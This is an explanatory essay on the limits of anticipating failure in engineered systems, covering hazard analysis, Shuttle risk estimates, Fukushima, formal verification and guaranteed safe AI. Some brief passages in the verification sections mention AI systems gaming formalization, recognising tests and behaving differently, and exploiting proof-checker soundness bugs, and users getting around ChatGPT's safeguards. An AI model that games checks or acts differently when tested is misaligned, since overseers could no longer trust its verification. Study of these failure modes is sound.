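# The limits of anticipating failure in complex engineered systems

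## What it means to anticipate a failure

Complex engineered systems, such as power grids, aircraft, chemical plants and large computer networks, have many parts that act on one another, often faster than a person can follow. Their designers try to anticipate failures, which means identifying possible failures before they happen and preparing for them. Preparing used to mean mostly preventing. Designers of the largest automated systems now assume that some part will break on any ordinary day, and they build the response into normal operation. Nobody can list everything that might happen to such a system, so it is unclear what preparation can guarantee. It might guarantee that only certain kinds of failure will occur, that failures will be rare, or that the damage will stay small.

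Answering that takes some vocabulary, and an ordinary passenger lift is complicated enough to supply most of it.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides a widely used set of definitions. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a failure is the event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is whatever people judge to have caused the error.

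Suppose the switch that detects a closed lift door has a worn contact that sometimes sticks. The worn contact is a fault. It can lie dormant for months because it does no harm while the doors close properly. One day a suitcase holds the door open, the contact sticks, and the controller records the door as closed. That false record is the error. If the lift then sets off with its door open, the error affects the passengers and becomes a failure. Many errors never cause a failure. Here, there may be no call waiting, or a second switch may still read "open" and cut the motor. The second switch is an example of redundancy, which means having more than one part that can do the same job.

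A hazard is a state of the system, such as a lift car moving with its door open, in which people can get hurt if conditions around it are unfavourable. An accident is an event in which harm occurs. A lift that stops between floors has failed, but if everyone climbs out unhurt, there has been no accident. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be.

Nobody can list a system's possible failures without first settling what counts as one. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for rather than by its written specification, because the specification may be wrong. People may then recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences. Del Frate (2014), in *Failure*, a philosophical study of how engineers use the word, found competing definitions throughout the engineering literature. Some engineers mean that a thing has broken, while others mean that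 it does not perform, which can be true of an artefact in perfect condition. One team of investigators described seat-belt buttons as failed and still functioning.

### Unsafe with every part working

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as the continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A system can have one property without the other. A lift that has answered every call for thirty years is very reliable, but it is unsafe if it also answers a call from a floor that is on fire and opens its doors there. A lift locked at the ground floor with the power off is safe but provides no service.

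The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has made this distinction central to safety engineering. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water that kept the reaction in check. The programmers had instructions that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the cooling water had only begun to increase, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

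Every component, including the software, did what its designers had specified, so more reliable components would not have helped. On the 2004 definitions the plant did have a fault, but it lay in the instruction to freeze the controls, which is harmless in many states of the plant and dangerous just after the catalyst goes in. The plant therefore failed even though no component did. This counts against the method of going through the parts one at a time and asking how each might break. Leveson makes the same point about a valve. An engineer can measure its reliability on a bench, but asking whether it is safe makes no sense without knowing what it is connected to.

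The pattern also appears outside chemistry. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost after its software treated sensor noise as a sign that the craft had reached the ground. *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems* (Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg, 2020), a study for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, describes a 2019 disruption around London's Victoria and London Bridge stations in which backup systems did not engage. No component had departed from its intended design, and a key factor was that the power supply had not critically failed.

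### Anticipation and resilience

If some failures arise from combinations that no one thought to examine, preparation cannot consist only of preventing the failures on a list. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the alternative its usual name, resilience. His 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, in a passage reprinted in *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007), defines anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they appear, and to learn from them.

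According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky in *Risk and Safety*, anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be, how probable it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse. Resilience requires much less prediction but larger reserves of money, energy, communications and organisational skill, general enough to use on a problem nobody had in mind. Wildavsky usually preferred resilience, but did not think anyone could rely on it alone. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, describes the choice as "the balance between them", because leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond.

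Engineering practice blurs Wildavsky's line between anticipation and resilience. Most lifts carry a device that clamps the car to its guide rails if it starts to descend too fast. Someone had to foresee a runaway car to install it, so the clamp is a product of anticipation. But it acts only after something has gone wrong, and it works whether the cause is a snapped rope or a defect in the drive that no one has ever seen. It is therefore more useful to define resilience as the ability to cope with a failure after it has begun, whether or not anyone foresaw it. A design can then have a good deal of both anticipation and resilience.

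### Four claims that sound alike

When the people responsible for a system say that its failures are under control, they may mean any of these:

1. We have listed the ways it can fail.
2. We know how often it will fail.
3. We know the most damage a failure can do.
4. We can recover.

It is tempting to hear the first as implying the rest. It doesn't, and each of the four can hold on its own.

The maker of a lift with a new kind of synthetic rope may know every way the rope can degrade but not how quickly any of them happens. It is also hard to be sure that such a list is complete. Avižienis and colleagues sorted faults by eight criteria, which would allow 256 combinations, judged 31 of them likely, and added that others might turn up. A city with ten thousand lifts, by contrast, can count the breakdowns each year and predict next year's total fairly well without having diagnosed any of them.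 That prediction holds only while the lifts, the passengers and the maintenance stay much the same.

A platform that raises a wheelchair user one metre to a shop entrance illustrates the damage claim. Whatever breaks, and in whatever order, nobody can fall more than a metre. The argument is attractive mainly because it needs no list of causes and no statistics. However, it covers only falls, not other injuries such as a hand caught in the mechanism.

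Recovering from a failure is different from knowing its cause or limiting its harm. A rescue crew with a hand winch can free passengers from a stopped lift without knowing why it stopped, but however skilled the crew is, it can't limit the harm to a passenger with a heart condition before it arrives. An empty goods hoist that falls down its shaft may do very little damage but never run again.

Only the claims about frequency and maximum damage state a bound, or justified upper limit, the first on the probability of failure and the second on the harm. Avižienis and colleagues include both in their definition of a dependable system, which must avoid failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Neither bound implies the other. For example, a lift car that falls only once in a million years can still fall the full height of the shaft. A list of possible failures provides no bound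 unless it is complete, because a missing entry may be the one that matters.

### Three meanings of "unforeseen"

After an accident, people usually ask first whether anyone saw it coming. The word "unforeseen" is too imprecise to answer them, because it covers at least three situations. In the first, no one involved had the possibility in mind. In the second, no one could have foreseen the event, because no reasonable inquiry at the time would have revealed it. In the third, someone did foresee it, but they or their superiors judged it too unlikely or too minor to act on.

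A crash in Lisbon in September 2025 shows how hard these can be to tell apart. The Glória funicular has two cars on a steep street, joined by a cable so that each balances the other. The cable snapped and a car derailed, killing 16 people. Euronews (2025) reported from the investigators' preliminary findings that when the cable snapped, the safety systems cut the power, which disabled the pneumatic brake, and that the manual brake was too weak to stop the car.

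Whether a failure could have been foreseen depends on who was looking, when, and by what means. *Broken cable caused fatal Lisbon funicular derailment* (Xun, 2025) reports that the cable parted at a fixing point hidden inside one of the cabins, where that day's visual checks could not have revealed the flaw. The inspectors that morning could not have foreseen the break, but the people who bought the cable may have been able to. ECO News' *Lisbon funicular cable uncertified, did not comply with specs says report* describes how the operator, Carris, sent suppliers the specification for a different Lisbon lift and did not notice the mistake. The cable was unsuitable for the swivels at its ends. However, Carris said after the preliminary report that no one could yet tell whether the wrong specification had played a part, and another cable from the same purchase had run normally for 600 days,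 while the one that broke lasted 337.

Early steam boilers come closer to the case where nobody could have known. Engineers in the first half of the nineteenth century knew that high-pressure boilers exploded, but they could not foresee the mechanism. As Leveson recounts, they understood little about how pressure built up or what corrosion did, and the safety devices they added did not work until the science had developed.

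The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is an example of discounted warnings. Rubber seals called O-rings had eroded on earlier flights, and engineers had voiced concern about how the seals would behave in cold weather. Carhart and colleagues call an event "unexpected" if people knew it was possible but underestimated its probability, and "unanticipated" if they did not recognise the possibility at all. The loss of *Challenger* was unexpected in this sense. The danger was already on record, so a longer list of hazards would have done little to prevent it.

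### What hindsight does to the question

Sorting accidents in this way means reconstructing what people knew beforehand, and people are bad at that once they know the outcome. In Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 paper that opened this line of research, students read a short account of a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. Other students were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won, and they rated that outcome as more likely than the uninformed group did. Across several such stories, the reported outcome was rated more likely than it was by uninformed readers in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. When Fischhoff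 asked another group to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known.

Attempts to replicate the original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The broader finding rests on more than that experiment. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 papers on the subject and distinguished three forms of the bias: misremembering one's own prediction ("I said it would happen"), thinking the event was inevitable ("it had to happen"), and thinking that one could have predicted it ("I knew it would happen").

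Each form of hindsight bias can shift an accident from one sense of "unforeseen" to another. People may remember someone mentioning a possibility that nobody considered at the time. They may believe a competent engineer would have caught something that was beyond anyone's knowledge. They may also treat one warning as the only one that mattered, when it was among many and most were false alarms. An organisation facing blame, however, has reason to call an accident unforeseeable when it merely failed to look for the danger.

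Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the discounted-warning case almost directly. They asked 76 Stanford students about a city that could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator to prevent a flood that would cost $1 million. The precaution was worth buying only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Among students deciding before any flood, 24% would have hired the operator. Among those given nearly identical evidence and told that the flood had happened, 57% held the city liable for not hiring one. A judge also warned some of the second group about hindsight and told them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no detectable difference. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which professional judges who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

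The flood study shows a gap between the two viewpoints but does not establish which was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underrate dangers that have not yet materialised. If so, the students who knew about the flood could have been closer to the truth. Learning from an accident is also not a bias. Roese and Vohs consider it proper to use that knowledge in the next design, but a mistake to attribute it to people who had to decide without it. Documents those people wrote before the event are better evidence of what they anticipated than anyone's memory, and for many engineered systems the most useful of these documents is the hazard analysis.

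## Listing what can go wrong in advance

A hazard analysis is a written account of how a system could cause harm, which engineers prepare before the system runs and revise when it changes. Much of this work uses four methods, each with a different starting point: a broken part, an accident, a sequence of events, or a command. The starting point largely determines what the analyst will miss. A hypothetical plant can illustrate the methods. Its reactor needs cooling water, which either of two pumps can supply on its own, but both pumps run off one power supply.

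### Up from the parts, down from the accident

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, grew out of US military procedures of the late 1940s. An engineer lists every component and each way it can fail, then traces the effects of each failure on the neighbouring parts and on the whole system. In a cooling system with two pumps, the line for the first pump might read "bearing seizes, pump stops, second pump takes over, no effect on cooling, flow meter reveals the fault." A power supply failure would be much worse because it would stop both pumps at once. Many teams also score each line from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

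Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is good at finding parts that can cause trouble by failing alone, but poor at finding dangerous combinations, because the analyst considers one failure at a time. For example, a seized pump bearing looks harmless only if the analyst assumes that a second pump works. A system with a thousand components has about half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three, so nobody extends the analysis very far into combinations.

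Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Here the analyst starts from the accident and works backwards, joining causes with logical gates. Under an AND gate, every cause must occur for the event above it to happen. Under an OR gate, any one is enough. The plant loses cooling if the power fails OR both pumps fail, and both pumps fail if the first AND the second do. Suppose that whenever the reactor needs cooling, each pump has a probability of 0.01 of failing and the power supply a probability of 0.0001:

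- both pumps fail: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- the power fails: 0.0001
- the plant loses cooling: 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002, ignoring the tiny chance that both happen together

That is about once in 5,000 occasions. Multiplying the pump figures is legitimate only if the pumps fail independently of each other.

Suppose the analyst left out a valve on the pipe that both pumps feed. Technicians sometimes close it, and the probability that they have forgotten to reopen it is 0.001. The true probability of the accident is then about 0.0012, six times the calculated figure. Errors in the listed numbers would have to be large to have as much effect. Doubling the failure probabilities of both pumps and the power supply would raise the answer only to 0.0006. Years of pump testing could make the 0.01 more precise without revealing anything about the valve. Adding a cause under an OR gate can never make the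 accident less likely, so an incomplete tree with accurate numbers is always too optimistic.

### Sequences and commands

Probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, combines event trees and fault trees to estimate how often a whole system will cause harm. The analyst lists events that could start trouble, such as a burst pipe, and draws an event tree for each one, with a branch wherever a protection might work or fail. The probabilities at the branches come from fault trees. If a pipe bursts once in a hundred years and cooling then fails with a probability of 0.0002, that sequence should occur about twice in a million years. The analyst adds up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in harm.

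Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, written for NASA, argue that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) generally works well for component failures that spread along the connections in the model, but typically does badly with interactions that have little to do with how the designers meant the parts to work together. *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after hot gas leaked past an O-ring in a booster rocket and struck the external fuel tank. *Columbia* was lost in 2003 after insulating foam from the tank punctured its wing. An analyst looking at a diagram of what each part does for the others would have little reason to connect the foam with the wing.

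Nancy Leveson thinks engineers can do better than the sociologist Charles Perrow's pessimism about complex systems implies. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst starts with constraints that the whole system must respect, rather than with broken parts. *System safety engineering*, an essay on Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, gives examples. The constraint at the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal would have been never to let methyl isocyanate touch water, and for the Mars Polar Lander, not to hit the surface with more than a set force.

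The analyst then maps who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back. The first main step is to identify commands that could be hazardous because they are wrong, missing, given at the wrong moment, or stopped too soon. The second is to work out what could cause each one, such as a faulty sensor, a misinformed operator, or controls that have degraded over the years.

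STPA suits the English chemical reactor whose computer held the cooling water at a low flow rate. "Increase the cooling water" is a command, and stopping it early is dangerous once the catalyst is in the vessel. An analyst going through the commands could find that case without assuming that anything had broken, though this is easier to say in hindsight. Advocates of STPA cite comparisons in which it found more causes than older methods did, but those comparisons don't show that it finds all of them. STPA also yields no probability to compare with a safety target, and it depends on what the analyst already knows about the physics. "Keep the hot gas inside the booster" is a sensible constraint, but an analyst must know how cold affects rubber to see how it could be violated.

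### What thirty years of Shuttle flights revealed

We can usually measure how much a list of possible failures leaves out only after some of the omitted failures have happened. The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA used that record to estimate in hindsight how dangerous the earlier flights had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the agency's latest probabilistic risk assessment, with everything it had learned from both accidents, to the Shuttle as it stood at significant points in its history. Benjamin and colleagues compared the results with estimates made at the time. Officials had been far more confident than any of the analysts. The New York Times (2005) reported that before *Challenger* they regularly put the odds of disaster at 1 in 100,000.

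| When | Who made the estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax, using more failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| Before 1986 | NASA officials | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | An unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
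| 2003 to 2010 | Full PRAs after *Columbia* | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| In hindsight | The latest PRA, applied to the first flight | 1 in 12 |

*Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. If the officials had been right, the chance of losing a crew that early would have been about 1 in 4,000. Using Weatherwax's figure, the chance was roughly even. The hindsight figure of 1 in 12 may be too high, since the people who calculated it knew about both accidents. If each of the first 24 flights had carried that risk, the chance of all 24 succeeding would have been only about 1 in 8. But even half that risk would be thousands of times higher than the officials' figure.

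Hamlin found that the risk fell by almost a factor of ten overall, but mainly after accidents, and that it barely improved over the first 25 flights. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after *Challenger* cut it by about 40%. It later rose by about 80% when NASA, to comply with a federal directive, stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris unexpectedly began to hit the orbiter.

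To separate the listed risks from the rest, Benjamin and colleagues reran the comparison as if neither accident had happened, resetting the probabilities of a catastrophic booster failure and a debris strike to the values analysts would otherwise have given them. The actual risk came out about five times as high as a careful probabilistic risk assessment of the day would have shown just before the 25th flight, and about three times as high by the 87th. This method can count only dangers that later caused an accident, so both figures leave out any that never did.

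Engineers knew before the *Columbia* accident that foam could damage the orbiter, just as they knew about the danger from the O-rings before *Challenger*. Benjamin and colleagues therefore class both dangers as underappreciated rather than unknown. They blame models that had not been properly tested and overconfidence from past successes.

### A margin for what the list leaves out

Engineers routinely reserve extra money, time and mass in case a project needs more than planned. Benjamin and colleagues propose doing the same for risk. An outside safety panel that advises NASA had called for a "healthy margin" in its 2014 report, warning that the real risk of the new Space Launch System rocket and Orion capsule could be significantly higher than calculated.

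The proposed margin for unlisted risk depends on the project. It is zero for a system that has flown at least 125 times and whose risk has levelled off. For a new system built from familiar technology under little time pressure, the unlisted risk is about equal to the listed risk. It rises to about 4 times the listed risk when the technology is new, the schedule is tight, and cost matters as much as safety, and to as much as 9 times under extreme pressure. For a complex new system the typical multiple is 4, which makes the total risk five times the listed risk. To meet a limit of 1 in 100, a team would then have to show a calculated risk of no more than 1 in 500. Benjamin and colleagues offer these figures as guidelines rather than a rule, and only for systems that have already had a full PRA.

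Most of the evidence comes from rockets. Among 19 launch vehicle families introduced between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with about 7% over the long run. The early Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, developed in a hurry because of the Cold War, started with about ten times their known risk. The American Delta, whose builders had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket, started with almost no hidden risk.

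Nuclear power offers a rougher check. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Benjamin and colleagues call the first modern probabilistic risk assessment of full scope, predicted one core melt in every 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012 there had been three in 15,080 reactor-years, about four times the predicted rate. However, the prediction was for American reactors, while the count was worldwide and included Chernobyl, which had a Soviet design.

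Multiplying the invented plant's estimate by five would raise it from 0.0002 to 0.001, close to the true 0.0012. The closeness is partly luck, since nothing in the calculation depends on the valve. The margin for what analysts will have missed is based on how much other analysts missed, and it does not help anyone find the omission. Using it is still better than assuming that the missing part is zero.

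### Proof as the strongest kind of list

In formal verification, computer scientists describe a system mathematically, specify what it must do, and prove that the description satisfies the specification. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, the proof covers every input and every order of events that the description allows, including cases that nobody thought of.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which came with a machine-checked proof. In these systems, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or, in some cases, when a machine crashes. In more than eight months of searching, the team found 16 bugs. Two were in the specifications, three in the verification tools,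 and eleven in what they call the shim layer, the code that connects the proved program to the operating system and the network.

Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi's programmers assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, so a partial one could crash the server. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a connection that can drop or repeat packets. A single lost packet could permanently hide an update from some users. The bugs in the tools were more worrying in principle, because two of them could cause an incorrect program to pass as verified.

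None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs there, and mature unverified systems have many such bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, and the result is cautionary, but it is also encouraging because the interface code and specifications containing the bugs typically amounted to a few hundred lines, which is much less to search. The team built a testing kit for those parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

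### Can a proof cover the world?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of assurance from programs to their effects on people. Their system has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which either proves that the AI meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it does. They regard a fault tree as a simple related method that makes deductions in probabilistic logic.

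Testing may not reveal every way a system can fail. People hired to attack a system may not find its worst behaviour. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A million miles of safe driving puts a bound on a car's failure rate only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may behave differently once they are used to the car. A system could also recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly.

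However, the proposal requires a world model that includes all potential future effects that matter to the specification, which brings back the completeness problem. Dalrymple and colleagues propose overestimating conservatively where feasible, which means allowing for more possibilities than will occur. For instance, an engineer who cannot predict where a pedestrian will walk can assume that the person might be anywhere within running distance, and prove that the car will stop in time. The engineer then does not need to list the pedestrian's reasons for stepping into the road, but still needs to know how fast people run and whether the brakes work.

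Critics doubt that formal verification can go much further. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers formally checked the landing software for internal flaws, but they had no proof that the craft would land. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and by one analysis software accounted for only around 20% of the risk. Another example is a leading 2022 simulation that could model one very simple cell for 20 minutes, far short of predicting what an arbitrary piece of DNA would do to a human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the developer of a popular software-testing library objects that the proposal moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. The speaker would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong.

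One reader replied that the critique attacks a broader claim than its targets made. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce certain listed pathogens is much easier than proving that everything it produces is harmless. That is right, but the easier proof requires someone to write the list. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research directions but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct. The approach looks strongest where a few well-understood quantities, such as speed and distance, determine whether anyone gets hurt, which is far from true of a requirement as broad as "cause no harm to people".

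### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs used to take so much work that few engineers could consider them, but that has changed. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and then proved the code correct. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reports an automated workflow that proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing software projects with almost no human labour and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Anthropic has produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines.

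The new zlib soon received the kind of scrutiny that Fonseca and colleagues had applied. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes giving an AI agent the code, with the proofs removed, and having it attack the code overnight. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the proved code, but they found two bugs outside it. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and the other was in Lean's runtime software, which every Lean program relies on. A malicious 156-byte file could trigger either bug.

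As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in deciding what to prove. The computer at the English reactor, for example, would have passed any proof that it froze the controls when notified of a fault. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that AI translations of plain language into formal specifications are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning, so a valid proof may provide false assurance. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) makes the same point about guaranteed safe AI, noting that a proof checker can guarantee that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Even with a correct specification, a robot running a verified program can act unsafely if its picture of its surroundings is wrong or an action has a different effect from the one modelled, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026)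 notes.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because AIs "are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

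Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different trick, in which a few lines appeared to prove Fermat's theorem because Lean's compiled code handled text differently from its logical definition. The kernel was sound, and a standard command revealed that the proof depended on trusting the compiler. Using several checkers is still worthwhile because, as Lean (2026) argues, disagreements between them expose bugs that no single checker would catch. However, someone using AI to search for a proof that fools all of them would test them harder than chance errors do.

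The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, runs the British programme most closely associated with guaranteed safe AI. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA explains that it changed the programme's course because general AI had advanced too quickly for specialised proof-writing systems to be worth building. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves £18 million from training such systems to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions. Much of the work left for people is therefore traditional hazard analysis.

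### Black swans and the warnings before Fukushima

A list of possible failures can be incomplete in many ways, but the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2020) argues in *Managing Failure Risks* that engineers can anticipate many kinds of rare failure. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, define "black swans" as "unforeseen and unforeseeable events of extreme consequence". Paté-Cornell thinks people use this popular term too freely, and that calling a failure a black swan afterwards is often a poor excuse for not having anticipated it.

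Warnings of a large tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were on record before one struck on 11 March 2011. In 2002 the plant's owner, TEPCO, was planning for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. That year a Japanese government panel concluded that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima. It put the chance of one somewhere along the trench at about 20% in 30 years. In 2008 a calculation for TEPCO based on the panel's assumption produced a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers considered the assumption too uncertain to act on and asked a civil engineering society to study it. TEPCO reported the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The sea flooded the site to a height of roughly 15 metres and knocked out most of the backup power, and three reactors melted down.

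TEPCO had reason to anticipate the tsunami, because in 2008 it had calculated how high a wave might be at the plant. The managers' doubts were understandable, since few seismologists expected a magnitude 9 earthquake there and many disputed the panel's forecast. But protecting the plant required only that they take the calculated height seriously, even if they could not predict the earthquake. The best counterargument is that acting might not have helped. Japan's Supreme Court held in 2022 that the state was not liable, partly because a seawall based on the 2008 figure would probably not have stopped the real wave, which was larger and came from a different direction. That reasoning does not extend to watertight rooms and generators on higher ground, which would not have needed such a precise forecast.

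Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as a known risk, arguing that one accident is not enough to tell whether the estimate was wrong or the plant was extremely unlucky. The 2008 calculation is good evidence that the risk was underappreciated.

The other two core melts fit Paté-Cornell's view less well. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators lacked instruments to show them what was happening, which the Reactor Safety Study had left out of its estimate. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators took actions that existing risk analyses did not cover. Someone might have thought of either problem, but no company had an estimate of it on file. "Black swan" was a poor excuse for Fukushima, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, where people had already identified the danger, but it is harder to dismiss when the danger was never listed.

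A single emergency generator helped two of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors avoid a meltdown. It stood on higher ground and was cooled by air rather than seawater. Two other air-cooled generators also survived the tsunami, but they couldn't deliver power because the water had flooded the switchgear they were connected to.

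## Building systems that expect their parts to fail

The air-cooled generator at Fukushima helped even though nobody had prepared the plant for a wave of that height. Large computing services rely on the same kind of protection every day. Their operators keep spare capacity ready and switch to it when something breaks, usually before anyone knows why. Engineers call this design for failure, which means building a system on the assumption that its parts will fail during normal operation.

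Builders of large systems have little choice but to expect failures, because the systems have so many parts. Suppose a machine fails, on average, only once in 30 years. Someone who owns one may never see it fail, but a company that owns 10,000 will see about 333 failures a year, or nearly one a day. Real equipment fails more often. Hamilton (2007), in *On Designing and Deploying Internet-Scale Services*, a collection of lessons from Microsoft's online services, expects several failures a day once a service has more than 10,000 servers and 50,000 disks. If a person had to act immediately on each failure, the service could not grow cheaply or reliably.

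Unlikely combinations of failures also occur more often as the number of servers grows. A combination that occurs on any given server on one day in a million will occur somewhere among 10,000 servers about every 100 days. Hamilton therefore advises caution before dismissing a combination as too rare to plan for.

### From Tandem's computers to Amazon's slogan

The main ideas are older than cloud computing. In the 1980s Jim Gray worked at Tandem, which sold computers designed to keep running when parts broke. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, analysed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 Tandem systems. A well-managed conventional system of the time failed about every two weeks and took about 90 minutes to recover. Tandem's systems averaged 7.8 years between reported failures, though Gray estimated the true figure at about half that because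 customers did not report every failure.

Much of the improvement came from pairing parts and replacing broken ones quickly. Suppose two disks hold the same data and each fails once a year. If a replacement takes a day, the data are lost only when the surviving disk fails during that day. One of the disks fails about twice a year, and each time there is a 1 in 365 chance that the other fails before the replacement is finished, so the pair loses data about once in 180 years. Cutting the replacement time to an hour increases that to about 4,400 years. This calculation assumes that the disks fail independently, which is never quite true, but Tandem's records fall within that range, with more than 5 million hours, or about 570 years, between double failures.

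Pairing works only if the broken part stops working entirely. The mathematician John von Neumann calculated that a machine made of unreliable parts would need 20,000-fold redundancy to run for 100 years between failures. He was assuming worse components than Tandem's, but Gray thought the main difference was that in von Neumann's model a failure in any bundle of wires brought down the whole machine. Tandem built its computers from separate "fail-fast" modules, which either worked correctly or stopped, so a faulty module could do no harm while its partner took over. Of roughly 50,000 hardware faults in Gray's sample, fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service.

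People and software caused most of the failures Gray counted once he had excluded early problems with new products and failures of disks that had no duplicate. Of these 107 failures, 42% came from administration (including maintenance and operators' mistakes), 25% from software, 18% from hardware and 14% from the environment, according to Connect2NonStop's *NonStop Trends and Wins* (2025).

Gray argued that running a second copy of a program is useful even though it has the same bugs, because most bugs left in mature software are transient. They depend on an accident of timing or a brief shortage of memory, so the same operation will usually succeed on a second attempt. Gray tested this on the logs of one program, a print manager running on several dozen systems. When a copy of it hit a software fault and stopped, its partner tried the operation again, and only one of 132 such faults recurred.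 One program is thin evidence for a general law, and a study of an IBM operating system, which Gray cites, found a lower recovery rate of 76% where recovery routines existed.

Amazon later made the attitude famous. The Next Web's *Werner Vogels* (2008) reports on a conference talk in which Vogels, the company's chief technology officer, said that "everything fails all the time." In All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* (2017), he calls Gray's report one of the fundamental papers on fault tolerance. The company gave its customers similar advice. *9.6 Architecting For The Cloud Best Practices Whitepaper*, a set of notes on an Amazon document, tells designers to be pessimists and assume that hardware will fail, outages will occur, a disaster will strike, and more requests will arrive than anyone expected.

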